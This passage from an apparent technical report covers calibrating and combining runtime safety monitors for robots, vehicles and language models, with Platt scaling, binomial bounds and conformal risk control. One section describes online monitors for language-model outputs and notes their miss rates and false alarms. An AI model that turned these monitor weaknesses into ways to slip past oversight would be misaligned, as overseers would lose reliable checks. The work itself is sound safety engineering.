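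Hidden caution can also be applied twice. Suppose the monitor's designers triple every estimated risk to be safe. The engineers who set the threshold don't know this, so they add their own margin and allow only a third of the risk that the costs justify. The system then continues only when the true risk is below 1 in 9,000, although the costs justify 1 in 1,000. If the engineers had known about the tripling, they could have cancelled it exactly by lowering the threshold from 0.999 to 0.997, which would have restored the original decisions.

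Some adjustments are impossible to undo. For example, if a monitor never reports more than 0.99, nobody can tell from its report whether the true probability is 0.991 or 0.9999.

These objections are right when the size of the error is known. But a threshold cannot correct an error of unknown size, especially one that varies between cases. Suppose the underwater vehicle's monitor reports 0.9995 in both clear and murky water, but the true probability is 0.9995 in clear water and 0.995 in murky water. A threshold above 0.9995 stops the vehicle in both, needlessly in clear water, and a lower one lets it continue in both, despite the lower probability in murky water. The monitor has to make the correction, because it can at least take the clarity of the water into account.

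A defender of calibrated estimates can reply that this monitor was badly calibrated, and that its designers should recalibrate it with logs from murky water. If those logs exist, that is the better solution. Hu found that fitting one number per model to labelled data cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Without logs, the designers have to decide what confidence the monitor should report.

Suppose the designers think the true probability in murky water is 0.9995 with 95% certainty and 0.995 otherwise. The average is 0.9993, which is above the threshold, so the vehicle continues. If they report the lower bound of 0.995, it switches. Expected loss depends only on the average, so using the average gives the better decision if the 95% is right. The dispute is about whether anyone can justify the 95%. To report a lower bound, the designers need to defend only the worst case, which they may be able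 to do with a physical argument or a proof.

Jha and colleagues accept this kind of one-sided error in a system's model of the world. They require any action that looks safe in the model to be safe in reality, but allow some safe actions to look unsafe.

Several devices or people may also use the same confidence. If it is conservative at every value, at most one in a thousand of the cases at or above 0.999 will fail, and a corresponding limit holds at any other threshold. An emergency stop and a speed limiter can therefore use different thresholds without their designers needing to know the monitor's errors. But a fleet manager who adds up the reported risks to decide how many recovery boats to hire would hire too many.

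Calibrated reporting is therefore the better policy when the calibration data match the conditions of use and the same team controls the monitor and the threshold. When conditions are new, or people outside the team will use the confidence, a lower bound is easier to defend, provided that the designers label it as one. They can also report the best estimate beside it for planning. Reporting a lower bound makes the monitor less calibrated, as happened when squaring the underwater vehicle's confidences raised the ECE.

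### What too much caution costs

At the threshold of 0.999, a system should accept up to 999 unnecessary fallbacks to prevent one failure. Even a perfectly calibrated monitor will therefore raise mostly false alarms when a failure is far worse than a fallback. Suppose 10 of 10,000 missions would fail, and the monitor catches 9 of them but also stops 5% of the safe missions. It raises about 509 alarms, and fewer than 2% are real. The monitor is still well worth using, because with L = 1000 and c = 1 it prevents 9,000 in losses from failures, while its fallbacks add about 509.

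The calculation holds only if every alarm gets a response. If the fallback is to call a human operator, the operator may stop taking alarms seriously after hundreds of false ones. If the operator ignores half of them, the monitor prevents 4 or 5 failures instead of 9. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists "alert overload" among the ways a monitor can fail, along with incomplete coverage and wrong thresholds. Lowering the confidence further would help the monitor detect a few more failures, but it could end up preventing fewer.

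False alarms are frequent in some of the systems already discussed. Lek and colleagues tested guard models on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them and the smaller Granite Guardian model flagged 72%. In the runway experiments of Dario and colleagues, the detector was wrong on about 20% of the images. A pair of monitors that checked the operating conditions and the familiarity of the image caught errors on 7.4% of all images and missed errors on 12.7%. They also rejected correct detections on 27.5% of all images, almost four for every error they caught.

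The fallback can also be dangerous. Jha and colleagues describe a self-driving car that moves over to give a cyclist more room, and a lane-keeping monitor that overrides the manoeuvre and steers back towards the cyclist. If the fallback itself leads to a failure with probability q, it costs c + qL on average, and the rule becomes

$$p > 1 - q - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If the backup fails with probability q = 0.002, the confidence threshold for switching falls from 0.999 to 0.997. This probability may also rise when confidence falls, because a current too strong for the underwater vehicle's main controller can be too strong for the backup controller too. At a confidence of 0.99, switching to a backup that fails 2% of the time makes the vehicle less safe. Delay can make a backup fail as well, since a car that brakes too late still hits the obstacle. This favors switching early, so *Towards Trustworthy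 Embodied Intelligence* asks designers to specify a deadline for each response.

Many false alarms come from treating every unfamiliar input as dangerous. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on a simulated cart that must balance a pole. They trained a small neural network to push the cart left or right, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. A run counted as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps.

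Under many settings, the cart's movements became very different from those in training, but the system kept a wide margin of safety. The controller coped on average with changes in the pole's mass, but did worse under stronger gravity and at certain pole lengths.

Lin and colleagues propose predicting the system's future path and measuring how close it comes to violating the safety requirement. Their monitor uses an adaptive method to keep its error rate near a target when conditions change. They note that this method alone makes the monitor overly cautious on unfamiliar data, so they also let the predictor learn from new conditions to reduce false alarms. However, their monitor is given perfect information about the system's state, the map and the obstacles. A vehicle that relies on learned perception would have to predict its path from estimates that may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

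## How is a raw monitor score turned into a trustworthy probability?

One of the underwater vehicle's monitors keeps a set of simulated positions and headings, weights each by how well it matches the sonar readings, and reports the weighted share that lies in the region where verification passed. This share is always between 0 and 1, but it may not match how often the assumption holds. A neural network's output scores have the same problem. For example, Mao and colleagues trained their safety predictors on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, although the real proportions were different, so the raw scores should not be read as frequencies.

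Engineers correct raw monitor scores using calibration data, which are cases kept out of training with known scores and outcomes. Some methods use these cases to estimate the probability, and others use them to calculate a lower bound on it. A third group only limits how often the monitor errs, without producing a probability.

### Platt scaling

Ruchkin and colleagues corrected each of their monitors with Platt scaling, a common method that fits a smooth curve from raw scores to probabilities. It turns a raw score m into a corrected confidence m′ as follows:

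$$m' = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(c\,\mathrm{LO}(m) + d\big)}, \qquad \mathrm{LO}(m) = \log\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

LO is the logarithm of the odds m/(1 − m), which are 9 to 1 for a score of 0.9. The calibration data determine only c and d. With c = −1 and d = 0, every score stays the same. With c = −0.5 and d = 0, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, which would suit an overconfident monitor. A larger d lowers every confidence. As long as c is negative, the scores keep their order, so Platt scaling does not change the ROC area.

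To choose c and d, Ruchkin and colleagues minimise a weighted loss over the calibration cases:

$$-\sum_j \Big[(1-\lambda)\,a_j \log m'_j + \lambda\,(1-a_j)\log(1-m'_j)\Big].$$

Here aⱼ is 1 if the assumption held in case j and 0 if it did not. The second term penalises high confidence in cases where the assumption failed, and the weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily. Standard Platt scaling uses λ = 0.5. A larger λ penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

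The amount of caution that λ adds follows from a short calculation. Take all cases with the same raw score, and let q be the fraction in which the assumption holds. If the fit could assign any value v to this score, the average loss would be

$$-(1-\lambda)\,q\log v - \lambda(1-q)\log(1-v).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)q}{v} = \frac{\lambda(1-q)}{1-v}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{(1-\lambda)q}{(1-\lambda)q + \lambda(1-q)}.$$

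The fit multiplies the true odds by (1 − λ)/λ. When λ = 0.5, this factor is 1, so the confidence v equals the true probability q. When λ = 0.8, the factor is 1/4, so a true probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes a confidence of about 0.69 (odds of 9 to 4).

The reduction is largest in the middle of the range, where 0.67 becomes 0.33. Near the top it is small in absolute terms, since 0.99 becomes 0.96, but it still matters for a strict threshold. A confidence of 0.999 requires a true probability of about 0.99975. An engineer who knows λ can undo the adjustment by multiplying the odds by four.

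### Why the curve can still be overconfident

The derivation assumes that each score can be given its own fitted value. Platt scaling has only two parameters for the whole range, so it can't set each value independently and can leave some scores too high. Suppose a monitor produces only three raw scores and the designers use λ = 0.8.

| Raw score | Cases | Assumption held | Observed frequency | Unrestricted fit | Platt scaling |
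|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Platt scaling gives the highest score a probability of 0.98, although the assumption holds in only 80% of those cases. The curve has to rise steeply between 0.1 and 0.5 to fit 2,000 cases, and it can only keep rising after that. The 100 cases at the top are too few to flatten it. Ruchkin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the hill-climbing car, whose monitor became less conservative in its top bin when they raised λ. They suggest work on calibration methods with conservative guarantees.

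Platt scaling assumes that the true frequencies follow its curve and that the calibration cases come from the same population as the cases in operation. It also doesn't account for sample size, so confidences from a fit to 50 cases look as precise as those from a fit to 50,000.

### A lower limit in each bin

Histogram binning groups the calibration cases by raw score instead of fitting a curve. The monitor then reports the frequency observed in each bin for later cases that fall into it. In a bin with few cases, that frequency can be too high by chance. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, therefore compute an exact confidence interval for each bin. A monitor that reports the lower end of this interval is conservative with a probability that the designers choose in advance.

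Suppose there are K bins, and the designers accept a probability δ that any of the intervals is wrong. If the event occurred s times among the n cases in a bin, the lower end is the smallest frequency θ for which

$$\Pr(S \ge s) \ge \frac{\delta}{2K}, \qquad S \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n,\theta).$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson limit, the lowest true frequency at which a result at least as good as the observed one would not be too improbable. Dividing by K spreads the allowed error probability across the K intervals, any of which could be wrong, and dividing by 2 splits each interval's share between its two ends.

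In the earlier worked example, the two-value monitor assigned 0.95 to a group with 744 safe cases out of 800, and 0.60 to a group with 150 out of 200. With δ = 0.05, the lower limits are about 0.907 and 0.67. Both limits are below the observed frequencies of 0.93 and 0.75, but the second is still above the monitor's original 0.60. With a probability of at least 95%, neither limit exceeds the true frequency in its group.

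That 95% refers to the draw of the calibration data, so up to one calibration set in 20 will produce a limit that is too high somewhere, and the engineers cannot tell whether theirs did. However, overconfident and underconfident cases can no longer cancel out unnoticed inside a bin, because every case in the bin now has the same confidence.

High confidence requires a lot of data. With ten bins, δ = 0.05 and no failures at all in the top bin, the lower limit there is

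$$0.0025^{1/n},$$

which is 0.942 for 100 cases and 0.994 for 1,000. A limit of 0.999, the threshold in the earlier switching example, takes almost 6,000 cases without a failure. A monitor that needs only the lower end can use the whole allowance δ/K for it, which reduces the number to about 5,300. More bins allow finer distinctions, but each bin then holds fewer cases and has a smaller share of δ. Separate limits for fog and clear weather cost the same way, since every combination of score range and weather counts as a bin.

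Park and colleagues assume nothing about the original network, which may be badly calibrated. If it separates the cases poorly, the limits will be low. But they assume that calibration cases and later cases come from the same distribution, and they exclude changed conditions and inputs manipulated by an attacker. One of their applications is a robot that uses camera images to predict whether its next action is safe, and acts only if the confidence is above a threshold.

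### Conformal calibration for image-controlled vehicles

Mao and colleagues bound the error another way, using conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive error bounds from how a new case would rank among the calibration cases. Their camera-based predictor estimates the probability that a vehicle will be safe a given number of frames later, without a model of the vehicle's motion or the camera.

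They first correct the raw scores. Of the seven standard methods they compared, isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, was best for the simulated racing car, and a relaxed version of the same idea was best for the other two vehicles. Then they bound the remaining error:

1. Sort a separate set of labelled cases by confidence and divide them into bins with equal numbers of cases.
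2. Draw N cases at random from one bin, with replacement, and compute the gap between their average confidence and the fraction that were safe.
3. Repeat the draw M times and sort the M gaps by size.
4. Take the gap at position ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the bound c, where α is the accepted probability of error.
5. For a new confidence g in this bin, report the interval from g − c to g + c.

With α = 0.05 and 99 draws, c is the 95th smallest gap. The draws must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. One further draw from the same bin is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that its gap exceeds c is at most 5%.

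The bound applies to the average over a group of cases, not to the prediction for a single image. Mao and colleagues also note that the guarantee is relative to the particular set of binned cases. This matters because repeated draws from the same cases add no new information. Suppose a bin holds just 20 cases, all with a confidence of 0.97 and all safe. Every draw has a gap of exactly 0.03, so the interval runs from 0.94 to 1. The lower limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 20 successes out of 20 is only 0.83. The difference matters less with large bins, and the team had 60,000 cases for this step for the racing car.

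Mao and colleagues tested the method on three systems. The racing car is safe while it stays on the track. The cart pole, a balancing task like the one Lin and colleagues used, is safe while the pole stays within 6 degrees of vertical. The Donkey Car, a small physical car with a camera, is safe while it stays in the right-hand lane.

| System | Intervals that contained the true error | Average bound c |
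|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 96.2% ± 4.8 | 0.092 |
| Cart pole | 96.1% ± 5.7 | 0.041 |
| Donkey Car | 98.5% ± 3.8 | 0.063 |

The target was 95%, so the intervals were reliable on average, although with this much spread some results must have fallen below it. The intervals are also fairly wide for safety purposes. With the racing car's average bound, a confidence of 0.99 gives a lower limit of only about 0.90, far below a threshold of 0.999. Ranking the signed gap (confidence minus frequency) would give a one-sided limit, which could be tighter for bins where the confidence is too low.

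For one convolutional network at the longest prediction horizon, the initial correction reduced the average calibration error (ECE) from 0.739 to 0.006 on the cart pole and from 0.280 to 0.075 on the Donkey Car. Another network on the Donkey Car improved only from 0.334 to 0.208, so the choice of predictor still mattered.

The method also needs many labelled failures, which are rare in real driving records. This is partly why the team used simulators for two of the systems. Labelling over 10,000 images for the Donkey Car took them 5 to 10 hours. Each calibration case must also come from an independent run, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. A thousand frames from ten runs may contain little more information than ten cases.

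*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) handles the dependence between frames by treating each whole episode as one case. The monitor estimates from images how far the system is from violating a safety rule, for example its clearance from a pedestrian, and reports a lower bound on that margin. The designers fix the probability that the bound holds, say 95%, and the reported margin varies with the situation. The bound can hold at every moment of an episode at once or, as a weaker guarantee, at one randomly chosen moment. Both versions require exchangeable episodes.

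### Limiting the error rate instead

Engineers who only want to know when to trigger the fallback may not need a probability. They can set a threshold on the raw score that limits how often the wrong action is taken.

An early example is *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* by Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), which describes a monitor for a network that recognises traffic signs. For each possible sign, the monitor measures how unusual the image would be as an example of that sign. It keeps the sign as a candidate if more than a fraction ε of the calibration cases were at least as unusual. If one candidate remains, the monitor accepts the prediction. If several remain, it raises an alarm, and if none remain, the input may be unlike anything in the training data. When the calibration cases and the new image are drawn independently from the same distribution,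 the true sign is missing from the candidates with probability at most ε.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos treat ε as the error rate of accepted predictions, but the guarantee covers all images, including those whose predictions the monitor does not accept. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the monitor processes 1,000 images. The true sign may be missing from 50 candidate lists. If the monitor accepts 500 predictions and all 50 errors are among them, 10% of the accepted predictions are wrong, so an ε of 0.05 does not justify a confidence of 0.95 in each accepted prediction.

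*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies thresholds to language models. As the model writes, a second model, called the verifier, gives a safety score after each step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold τ. It can raise a false alarm on a safe output or miss an unsafe one. The designers choose which of these two error rates to limit, and there are two rules for setting τ.

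### The average rule and the high-probability rule

The average rule limits the false alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets. It uses the safe outputs in the calibration data. If there are n of them and a threshold would wrongly flag k, the designers choose the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{k}{n} + \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

With 99 safe outputs and a target of ε = 0.05, k + 1 can be at most 5, so the threshold may cause at most four false alarms in the calibration data. With fewer than 19 safe outputs, even a threshold that causes no false alarms fails to meet the target.

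*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the rule, and its proof explains the extra 1. The 99 calibration outputs and the next safe output make 100. If they are exchangeable, the next output is equally likely to be any of the 100, so a threshold that flags at most five of them flags the next one with probability at most 5%. The designers do not have the next output yet, so they assume the worst and count it as a false alarm, which leaves room for four among the other 99.

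The last step of the proof requires that a more lenient threshold never causes more false alarms, which is true. The same condition would not hold for accidents if the fallback could cause accidents itself. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the error can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some cases where the condition fails, provided that the chosen threshold is stable, which roughly means that leaving out one calibration case hardly affects the result.

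According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this guarantee holds on average over both the calibration data and the new case. A company usually calibrates its monitor once, and its threshold may be worse than average. If the scores vary continuously, about 44% of calibration sets with 99 safe outputs give an actual false alarm rate above 5%, and 2% to 3% give a rate above 10%.

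To address this, designers using the high-probability rule compute an upper confidence limit on the true false alarm rate for each threshold, then choose the highest threshold whose limit is at most ε. The true rate is then at most ε for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. The table shows how many false alarms each rule allows in the calibration data for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, using exact binomial limits.

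| Safe calibration outputs | Average rule | High-probability rule |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | No threshold qualifies |
| 99 | 4 | 1 |
| 999 | 49 | 38 |

The high-probability rule is much stricter with little data, but the difference shrinks as the data grow. Schirmer and colleagues used a more general limit, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends the exact binomial limit whenever each case is either right or wrong, because it is the most precise. The thresholds Schirmer and colleagues used were therefore probably a little stricter than necessary.

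### Tests on language models

Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on three data sets. The first was MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A verifier trained on mathematical reasoning scored each step of their solutions. The second, FineHarm, contains single exchanges with harmful and harmless answers. The third, from Anthropic, contains longer conversations in which testers tried to get harmful answers from a model.

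Both rules kept false alarms within their guaranteed limits and performed about as well as e-valuator, a more complicated method that trains a separate estimator for every step and tests statistically whether the output is going wrong. On MATH, e-valuator caught more wrong solutions in some settings but raised its alarms later. One version of e-valuator also exceeded the permitted false alarm rate for Mistral at targets of 5% and 10%. The simple thresholds raised their correct alarms about halfway through the solution, so the rest does not have to be generated.

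The share of unsafe outputs that the monitors caught depended mostly on the verifier. On FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for exactly this task, the two rules caught nearly all harmful answers. On the Anthropic conversations, where the verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, they caught less than 80%. In a test on MATH, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the lowest probability that Mistral assigned to any word fragment in each step. This signal takes almost no extra computation, but at a false alarm rate near 30%, the monitors caught only about half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% with the original verifier.

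Calibration cannot make up for a weak signal. The limit on false alarms holds even if the scores are random numbers, because the designers can always lower the threshold until alarms are rare. A monitor can therefore meet its false alarm guarantee and still miss most of the unsafe outputs.

For safety, the guarantee on missed detections is more relevant. Schirmer and colleagues obtain it by applying the same rules to the unsafe calibration outputs and choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target. They know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on this rate. The limit held in their tests on MATH, but strict targets caused many false alarms, especially for Claude. Collecting enough wrong solutions for calibration also takes longer with a better model. Claude gets one problem in ten wrong, so 99 wrong solutions require about 990 problems.

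The probability that a solution is correct after passing a monitor depends on how often the model is right, so even a guaranteed missed detection rate is not enough to determine it. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of wrong solutions and falsely flags 20% of correct ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 solutions, 720 correct and 5 wrong ones pass, and the probability that a passing solution is correct is 0.993. If the model is right 26% of the time, 208 correct and 37 wrong ones pass, and the probability falls to 0.85. To state a conservative confidence, engineers would have to take labelled solutions from the model in use, select those that pass the monitor, and compute a lower limit on the fraction that are correct.

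## How are confidences in several assumptions combined into one?

Calibration corrects one monitor at a time, but a safety proof usually depends on several assumptions. The proof for the underwater vehicle depends on at least six. The vehicle compares a single confidence with its fallback threshold, so it has to combine the monitors' confidences, and the result depends heavily on how it combines them. If six monitors each output 0.95, the product of their confidences is 0.74 and the average is 0.95.

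In the composition paper, Ruchkin and colleagues propose a method they call CoCo, short for confidence composition. It has three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula over those assumptions that is enough to guarantee safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it.
3. Combine the confidences with a rule that suits the formula.

For the first step, they divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and run the verification tool on each box. Together, the boxes that pass form one large assumption, which is sufficient for safety but hard to monitor directly. They therefore split it into smaller assumptions that available monitors can handle. The formula that combines the smaller assumptions must imply the large one, so any mismatch makes the result too cautious rather than too confident.

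### From a formula to a number

The simplest formula requires every assumption to hold. The position paper avoids some needless caution by asking which assumptions matter at the moment. Let D mean that the vehicle's detector reports an obstacle, and number the six assumptions in the order of the earlier list. The starting state (A₁), the dynamics (A₂) and the pipe readings (A₄) always matter. With no obstacle reported, it also matters that the detector has not missed one (A₅). With an obstacle reported, it matters that the obstacle is real (A₆) and that its estimated distance is accurate (A₃). This gives

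$$(\neg D \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_5)\;\vee\;(D \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_6).$$

The formula in Ruchkin and colleagues' position paper has A₅ and A₆ swapped, which contradicts their own explanation and is almost certainly a mistake. Copying it would be dangerous because the monitor would ignore missed obstacles whenever the detector reported none.

The vehicle can always determine whether D is true, so only one half of the formula applies at a time. If every confidence is 0.95, multiplying the relevant confidences gives 0.81 when no obstacle is reported and 0.77 when one is.

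CoCo rewrites other formulas as a list of alternatives joined by "or" and then applies standard identities. For example, the probability that at least one of two assumptions holds is the sum of their separate probabilities minus the probability that both hold.

After this step, the only missing quantities are probabilities that several assumptions hold together, so CoCo needs a rule only for that case.

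### Five rules for assumptions that must all hold

Ruchkin and colleagues compare five rules. M₁ to Mₙ are the calibrated confidences.

| Rule | Combined confidence | Result for 0.9 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n$ | 0.72 |
| Power product | $(M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n)^n$ | 0.52 |
| Weighted average | $w_1 M_1 + \cdots + w_n M_n$ | 0.85 with equal weights |
| Logistic regression | $1/(1+e^{-w_0 - w_1 M_1 - \cdots - w_n M_n})$ | Depends on the fitted weights |
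| Sequential Bayes | $C_t \cdot \Pr(M_1,\ldots,M_n \mid \text{all hold}) / \Pr(M_1,\ldots,M_n)$ | Depends on the data and on earlier readings |

The product is correct if the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent. The power product is more cautious, and the added caution grows quickly with the number of monitors. For example, six confidences of 0.95 give a power product of 0.16.

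In the weighted average, the weights add up to 1 and each is inversely proportional to the variance of its monitor's output. This is a standard way to combine noisy measurements of the same quantity. Here the monitors measure different things, and a monitor whose output barely varies gets nearly all the weight, even if that output is uninformative. A more basic flaw is that an average is never below the smallest confidence, while the probability that two assumptions both hold is never above the probability of the less likely one. With equal weights, confidences of 0.95 and 0.05 average to 0.50, although both assumptions hold together at most 5% of the time.

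Logistic regression and sequential Bayes need joint data, which are records of all the monitors and assumptions at the same moments. Logistic regression treats the confidences as ordinary inputs and learns a weight for each. Sequential Bayes carries a confidence Cₜ forward from one moment to the next and raises it when the current combination of readings is more common when all the assumptions hold than when at least one fails. For example, if the readings are four times as common when all the assumptions hold, a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.8. A second, equally favourable set of readings raises it to 0.94. That second increase is justified only if the new readings add evidence, but readings taken a moment apart often contain the same error.

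The other three rules do not need joint data, so separate teams can each build and calibrate their own monitors. This is a large practical advantage when the records come from different tests.

### From the assumptions to safety

The combined number is a confidence that the assumptions hold, but it can also serve as a confidence in the vehicle's safety without becoming less conservative. The only condition is that the assumptions are sufficient for safety, which makes the probability that they hold a lower bound on the probability of safety. Any bound on the conservative calibration error (CCE) for the assumptions therefore also applies to safety.

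The corresponding theorem for the expected calibration error (ECE) needs more, because ECE also counts unnecessary caution. A monitor of assumptions is too cautious about safety if the system often survives when they fail. Ruchkin and colleagues call a model or assumption "safety-relevant" if this rarely happens, and they measure it with two numbers. The first, e₁, limits the fraction of safe runs among real runs that the verified model does not cover. The second, e₂, limits the fraction of safe runs among modelled runs that violate the assumptions. If the combined confidence has an ECE of at most e₃ against the assumptions, then

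$$\mathrm{ECE}(\text{against safety}) \le e_1 + e_2 + e_3.$$

The two case studies allow a rough check of the theorem's bound. When the assumptions failed, 18% of cases were still safe for the hill-climbing car and 6% for the underwater vehicle, and these figures can stand in for e₁ + e₂. The product's ECE against the assumptions was 0.087 for the car and 0.109 for the vehicle. The theorem therefore bounds the ECE against safety at about 0.27 for the car and 0.17 for the vehicle, and the measured values were 0.129 and 0.107. The bound is loose partly because the last step of its derivation treats the assumptions as if they always failed.

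The theorem leaves open how large e₃ is, which depends on the rule. For the product of two monitors whose maximum calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂ (now the errors of the monitors), the paper proves

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(M_2)} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1 e_2,$$

apart from a case that matters only when the errors are very large. The proof relies on three conditions:

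- the assumptions are independent of each other among cases with the same combined confidence;
- once a monitor's own confidence is known, the combined confidence adds no information about its assumption;
- knowing the combined confidence does not increase the variance of either monitor.

Because of the variance term, this limit is smallest for monitors whose outputs hardly vary, which are also the least useful. Even two perfect monitors have a limit of 0.083 if their outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The limit for the weighted average is never below 0.5, and there is no limit on its CCE, because the average can be high even when one confidence is very low.

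### A tighter limit for the product

For the product's CCE, the paper needs only the first two conditions. Its published limit simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CCE} \le \frac{(1+e_1+e_2)^2}{4} - e_1 e_2$$

whenever e₁ + e₂ is at most 1. Two perfect monitors (e₁ = e₂ = 0) get a limit of 0.25, and two monitors with errors of 0.05 get 0.30. The first figure is suspicious, because multiplying two correct probabilities of independent events should not overstate anything.

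The slack comes from a step in the proof that allows both confidences to be as low as their product, x, on average. Each confidence must be at least x, since neither can exceed 1, but they cannot both be that low. For example, if the product is 0.5 and one confidence is 0.5, the other must be 1. For perfect monitors, allowing both to be that low gives a probability of only x² that both assumptions hold, and the gap x − x² reaches 0.25 at x = 0.5.

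The following derivation is this report's own and does not appear in the paper. Take all cases in which the product is some x above zero, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average confidences of the two monitors in those cases. Since M₂ = x/M₁, one confidence falls whenever the other rises, so their covariance cannot be positive. Therefore

$$\mu_1\mu_2 = x - \mathrm{Cov}(M_1, M_2 \mid M_1M_2 = x) \ge x.$$

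For example, suppose the confidences in two assumptions are 0.9 and 0.5 in half the cases, and 0.5 and 0.9 in the other half. Their product is 0.45 in every case, while the product of their averages is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The published proof would use 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20.

By the paper's second condition, the first assumption holds in at least a fraction μ₁ − e₁ of these cases, and the second in at least μ₂ − e₂. If both numbers are non-negative, the independence condition allows multiplying them:

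$$\Pr(A_1 \wedge A_2 \mid x) \ge (\mu_1 - e_1)(\mu_2 - e_2) \ge x - e_1\mu_2 - e_2\mu_1 + e_1e_2.$$

The product therefore overstates the probability by at most e₁μ₂ + e₂μ₁ − e₁e₂. Neither average can exceed 1, so

$$\mathrm{CCE} \le e_1 + e_2 - e_1e_2.$$

If μ₁ is less than e₁, then x is too, and a confidence below e₁ cannot exceed the true probability by more than e₁. The same argument applies to the second monitor, so the limit holds in every case.

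The limit is now zero for perfect monitors, and 0.0975 instead of 0.30 for two monitors with errors of 0.05 each. No smaller limit is possible under these conditions. For example, suppose two independent assumptions each hold 95% of the time and their monitors always report 1. The product of the reported confidences is 1, but the probability that both assumptions hold is 0.9025, so the error is 0.0975, equal to the limit.

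The argument depends only on overstatement, so e₁ and e₂ can be the monitors' CCEs, with negative values counted as zero. If the two conditions hold, the product of two conservative monitors' confidences is therefore also conservative.

The limit also extends to more monitors, which Ruchkin and colleagues left to future work. The average of a logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average, so the product of the average confidences is again at least x. If all n assumptions are independent given the product, the limit becomes

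$$1 - (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n).$$

Six monitors, each with an error of 0.05, could together overstate the probability by up to 0.26. To keep the total below 0.05, each error would have to be below about 0.0085.

Under the tighter limit, when the errors are equal, the largest possible overstatement grows with x and is greatest at the top of the range. Ruchkin and colleagues conclude from their own theorem that low values of the product should not be trusted to be conservative, which led them to the power product. But raising the product to a power barely lowers the highest values, since 0.98 squared is still 0.96.

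### What the two case studies measured

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the rules on two simulated systems with neural controllers, each with two assumptions and two monitors. One system is a car that climbs a hill and counts as safe if it reaches the top by step 110. They ran it 2,002 times, each time on one of two hills. The assumption about the car's dynamics holds only on the less steep hill. The other assumption concerns the starting position and the sensor noise.

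The underwater vehicle made 194 runs. It started each run 12 to 22 metres from the pipe, heading towards it, with a 33% chance of a stuck fin that limited how sharply it could turn. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were in the region where verification had passed. The other tested whether the last four observations fitted the dynamics model.

The table shows how well each rule predicted safety. The first number in each cell is for ordinary Platt scaling (λ = 0.5), and the second is for the version that penalises overconfidence more heavily (λ = 0.8). All values are averages over 20 random splits of the data, half for tuning and half for testing.

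| Rule | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: ROC area | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: CCE | Vehicle: ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 → 0.315 | 0.456 → 0.465 | 0.699 → 0.693 | 0.111 → 0.191 | 0.316 → 0.002 | 0.796 → 0.793 |
| Dynamics monitor alone | 0.241 → 0.274 | 0.436 → 0.437 | 0.674 → 0.670 | 0.239 → 0.125 | 0.317 → 0.162 | 0.659 → 0.653 |
| Product | 0.129 → 0.223 | 0.180 → 0.176 | 0.784 → 0.779 | 0.107 → 0.310 | 0.184 → −0.080 | 0.821 → 0.818 |
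| Power product | 0.213 → 0.273 | 0.175 → 0.169 | 0.784 → 0.779 | 0.239 → 0.466 | −0.044 → −0.164 | 0.821 → 0.818 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 → 0.172 | 0.467 → 0.228 | 0.742 → 0.749 | 0.188 → 0.120 | 0.417 → 0.051 | 0.807 → 0.827 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 → 0.276 | −0.018 → −0.237 | 0.764 → 0.761 | 0.079 → 0.258 | 0.143 → −0.048 | 0.829 → 0.827 |
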